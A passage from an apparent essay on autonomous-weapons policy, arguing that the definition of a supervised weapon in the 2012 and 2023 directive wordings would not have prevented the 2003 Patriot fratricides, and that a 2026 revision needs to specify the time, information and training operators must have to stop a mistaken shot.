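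The definition concerns the weapon's design, but the failures of 2003 had as much to do with the crews' situation. Patriot had a hold and an abort command, so it would probably have qualified as a supervised weapon on the night it shot down White. The directive also allows supervised defence against time-critical attacks, which would seem to cover automatic fire at ballistic missiles.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another revision, so the 2012 and 2023 wordings may not match the rules now in force. Unless the revision specifies the time, information and training that an operator must have, a commander could comply with it and still leave a crew no better able than Echo's to stop a mistaken shot.
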